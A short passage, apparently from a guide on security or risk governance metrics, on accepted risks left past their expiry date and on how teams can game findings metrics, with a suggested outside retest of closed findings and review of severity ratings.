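The third measure is the number of accepted risks that have passed their expiry date without a new decision, which should be zero. Each one means the system is running with a known weakness that nobody currently in charge has agreed to. A common cause is a change of risk owner, so a new owner should review every open acceptance in the first month.

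Teams can improve all these numbers without making the system safer, for example by closing findings early or rating them as minor. A simple check is for someone outside the product team to retest ten randomly chosen closed findings each quarter. If three still work, the reported time to fix means very little. The same person can review the severity ratings and ask how many serious findings changed a permission, a contract, a staff rule or the decision to keep the system on.
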